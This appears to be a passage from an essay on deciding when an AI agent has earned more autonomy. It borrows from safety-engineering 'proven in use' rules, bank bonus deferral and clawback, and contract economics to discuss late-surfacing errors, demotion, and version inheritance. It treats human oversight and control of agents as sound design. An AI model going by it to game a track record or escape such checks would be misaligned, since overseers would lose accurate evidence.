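Safety engineers have strict rules for using a clean record as evidence. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. A plant may use a component not certified to the standard if it is "proven in use".

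According to the 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023), this requires recorded hours of use, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one, and a formal system for recording failures that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A record that mixed the two would consist mostly of safe failures, because everyone notices when the plant shuts down for no reason, while a dangerous failure leaves the plant unprotected and may stay hidden until the pressure rises.

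A support article by Omron, which makes industrial controls, adds that the assessment must consider how complex and novel the component is and what would happen if it failed. The plant may then use only the functions that meet the requirements. For an AI agent, this would mean that a good record in fixing bugs would not entitle it to change backup settings.

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains how many hours of use are enough. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires 70% confidence, so a component needs 12 million hours without a failure to show a failure rate below one per ten million hours. The rule of three is the same calculation at 95% confidence, which would require 30 million hours.

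Ten thousand cars running around the clock would reach 12 million hours in 50 days. That is good evidence against faults that are equally likely to appear in any hour, but a 50-day test that began in March would not reveal a fault that appears only on 29 February. Likewise, a thousand copies of an agent can perform 300,000 actions in a month, but errors that take more than a month to surface will not have appeared yet.

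Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls a case from work for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. A reviewer judging such a claim would need to know who was recording failures and whether the software had ever faced the conditions that matter in a reactor.

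### When a late error surfaces

The team should be ready to reverse a promotion as the evidence behind it ages. Suppose it promotes its agent on day 85, when the weighted count reaches 300. By day 120, the same 850 actions count as 477. If one error in them has surfaced by then, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.7/477, or 1.0%, so the agent still qualifies. If two have surfaced, the bound is 6.3/477, or 1.3%, and the agent should lose its promotion.

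If the team repeats the test this way on day 120, it will demote about half of the 1% agents that had passed, but only about 1% of the 0.1% agents. The team should also search the agent's other work for the same mistake, including everything it has done since its promotion.

The team needs logs that go back far enough to show which agent took which action. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, a tool that kept only the last two megabytes of each transcript would have lost 48% of the data. Their own log, which leaves out the content of messages and files, took up only 15 megabytes for five months of one developer's work with agents.

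Retroactive demotion can discourage people from reporting errors. If a department depends on its agent, its staff have a reason to fix a late error quietly. The team can reduce this risk by having someone outside the department audit a sample of the work.

### Bankers' bonuses

Bank regulators have written detailed rules for losses that surface late. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, sets them. Its *Remuneration* rules require larger banks to hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a senior risk-taker's bonus, and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. The bank can release part of the money each year. For at least seven years after the award, the bank must also be able to reclaim money it has already paid, a power known as clawback. For senior managers, the bank can extend this period to ten years if an investigation is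 under way.

The bank holds back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. If it releases this in four equal yearly parts and a serious error surfaces after three and a half years, only £117,000 is left to cancel, and the bank has to try to reclaim the rest. A team with an AI agent has an even stronger reason to withhold authority early, because the team often can't undo what the agent has done.

Until October 2025, some senior managers had to wait seven years to receive their full bonuses. In *PS21/25* (2025), the PRA reports that about 70% of the bad outcomes in its data came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. More than a fifth surfaced in the fourth year, which is a good argument against the three-year period that some respondents wanted. The true shares surfacing within three and four years are probably lower, because the data leave out bad outcomes that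 had not yet come to light.

The PRA also expects banks to stop releasing a bonus while an investigation could still reduce it, and to consider cutting the pay of managers who should have noticed the problem. A company could likewise suspend promotions while it investigates an agent's error, and hold the person who approved the agent's autonomy partly responsible.

### When to pay for work whose errors show late

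The developer or operator of an AI agent has money at stake, so a customer can hold back part of the fee until errors have had time to surface. The agent itself has no pay to withhold. Demoting it limits what it can do next, but doesn't give it a reason to be more careful unless its developer uses the demotion in training.

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out how long to hold back pay in such cases. In their basic model, one side (here the developer) makes a single, secret choice between careful and careless work. Careful work costs more. Evidence about the choice arrives over time, and the customer can base a bonus on that evidence but can't impose a fine. Delaying pay is costly because the developer is less patient than the customer. The difference between their discount rates is Δr.

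If the evidence consists of failures, the best possible record is one without any. The 2019 version of the paper measures how strongly a clean record at time t points to careful work as

I(t) = 1 − (chance of no failure by t after careless work) / (chance of no failure by t after careful work)

I(t) can only rise or stay level, because the customer never loses evidence. If both sides are neutral toward risk, the customer should pay the bonus only for the best possible record, and on at most two dates. If the developer has no attractive alternatives, a single date is enough, the one that maximizes

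e^(−Δr × t) × I(t)

The customer waits as long as the evidence grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of delay.

Suppose an agent performs 300 actions on one day. Its true error rate is 0.1% if the developer was careful and 1% if not, and errors surface after 90 days on average. If Δr is 10% a year, the best date for the bonus is about day 211, when 90% of errors have surfaced. The bonus then costs the customer about $1.16 for each dollar the developer spends on extra care, compared with $1.89 if the customer decides on day 30. If errors take 900 days on average, the best date is about day 855, when only 61% have surfaced.

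If the developer has other attractive offers, the customer has to pay a certain amount anyway and should generally pay sooner. The customer may then split the money into an early payment to persuade the developer to accept and a later one to reward careful work.

In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), the same economists find that very long mandatory delays in paying bonuses always backfire in their model of banking. Moderate delays reliably reduce risk only if bankers have good alternatives to their current jobs. Their 2021 summary explains that shareholders who want risk can change other parts of the contract, such as the fixed salary or the size of the bonus. The economists would rather make shareholders bear more of the losses. For AI agents, a comparable measure would be making the operator liable for damage to other people.

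Agents also differ from bankers because many customers can run copies of the same agent. If one customer finds a late error, it is also evidence about the other customers' copies. A developer that collected such reports could correct the track record of every copy, but it would also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about the errors.

### What a new version inherits

When a team switches to a new version of its agent, the old version's hidden errors remain in the work. After 90 days at ten actions a day, there are 569 open outcomes and, at an error rate of 1%, about 5.7 hidden errors. All of these should carry over to the new version's count, because otherwise the team could avoid the cap by updating the agent.

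Only part of an agent's clean record should carry over to a new version. If none of it does, the new version needs 85 days to earn its promotion. With an update every 90 days, each version would work with more autonomy for only five days. If the new version starts with a weighted count of 150, it qualifies after about 57 days and has 33 days left. The team could grant this credit if the tasks and tools stay the same and the new version passes tests based on the old one's late errors. Khan and K S would also let an upgrade trigger their automatic demotion, for example if the new version hands back a larger share of its edits unchecked.

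UK banking has a similar rule for people who change jobs. When a new employer replaces a banker's deferred bonus, it must be able to cut the replacement if the old bank later finds misconduct, a material error or a serious failure of risk management. A downturn in the old bank's profits isn't a valid reason. By the same logic, when an agent moves to another team, its record should still include its own errors that surface later, but not bugs caused by its old surroundings.

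### What caution costs

All of these rules delay useful work. AWS notes that releasing a change to one region at a time would carry the least risk of widespread trouble, but could take weeks. While an AI agent is delayed, people do the work in its place and make errors of their own. If their true error rate is 2%, they make six errors in every 30 days of delay, whereas the agent, at 1%, would make three.

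People's errors surface late too, so a fair comparison has to correct both records. Suppose both kinds of error take 90 days on average to surface. Over five years of steady work, the people's observed error rate is 1.9%. After the agent's first month, its observed rate is 0.15% on average, so it looks 13 times better than the people when it is only twice as good. As when comparing two agents, the team should compare work of the same kind and age and use the same auditor, who shouldn't know who did what.

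The people's error rate is also a more sensible standard than an arbitrary limit. To show that the agent's rate is below 2%, the team needs a weighted count of 150. The agent reaches that after about 57 days instead of 85.

Even this may be too cautious, because an upper bound describes something close to the worst case. Suppose the team thought before the trial that the agent's error rate was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After 30 days without a known error, the chance that it is 5% has fallen to 14%, and the expected rate is 1.6%. That is lower than the people's 2%, so promoting the agent right away would prevent errors on average.

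But if errors take 900 days on average to surface, the same clean month leaves a 45% chance that the error rate is 5%. The expected rate is then 2.8%, and people should keep doing the work. When the team doesn't know how long errors take to surface, a cap is a reasonable compromise, because the agent can do some of the work while the team waits for more evidence.

The comparison also has to include how long each error does damage. Suppose every error corrupts data until someone finds it, and people's errors surface after 30 days on average while the agent's take 90. If people make six errors in 300 actions and the agent makes three, the people's errors cause a total of 180 days of corruption and the agent's cause 270. An early track record won't show this, because errors that surface more slowly do more damage and are less likely to have been found yet.
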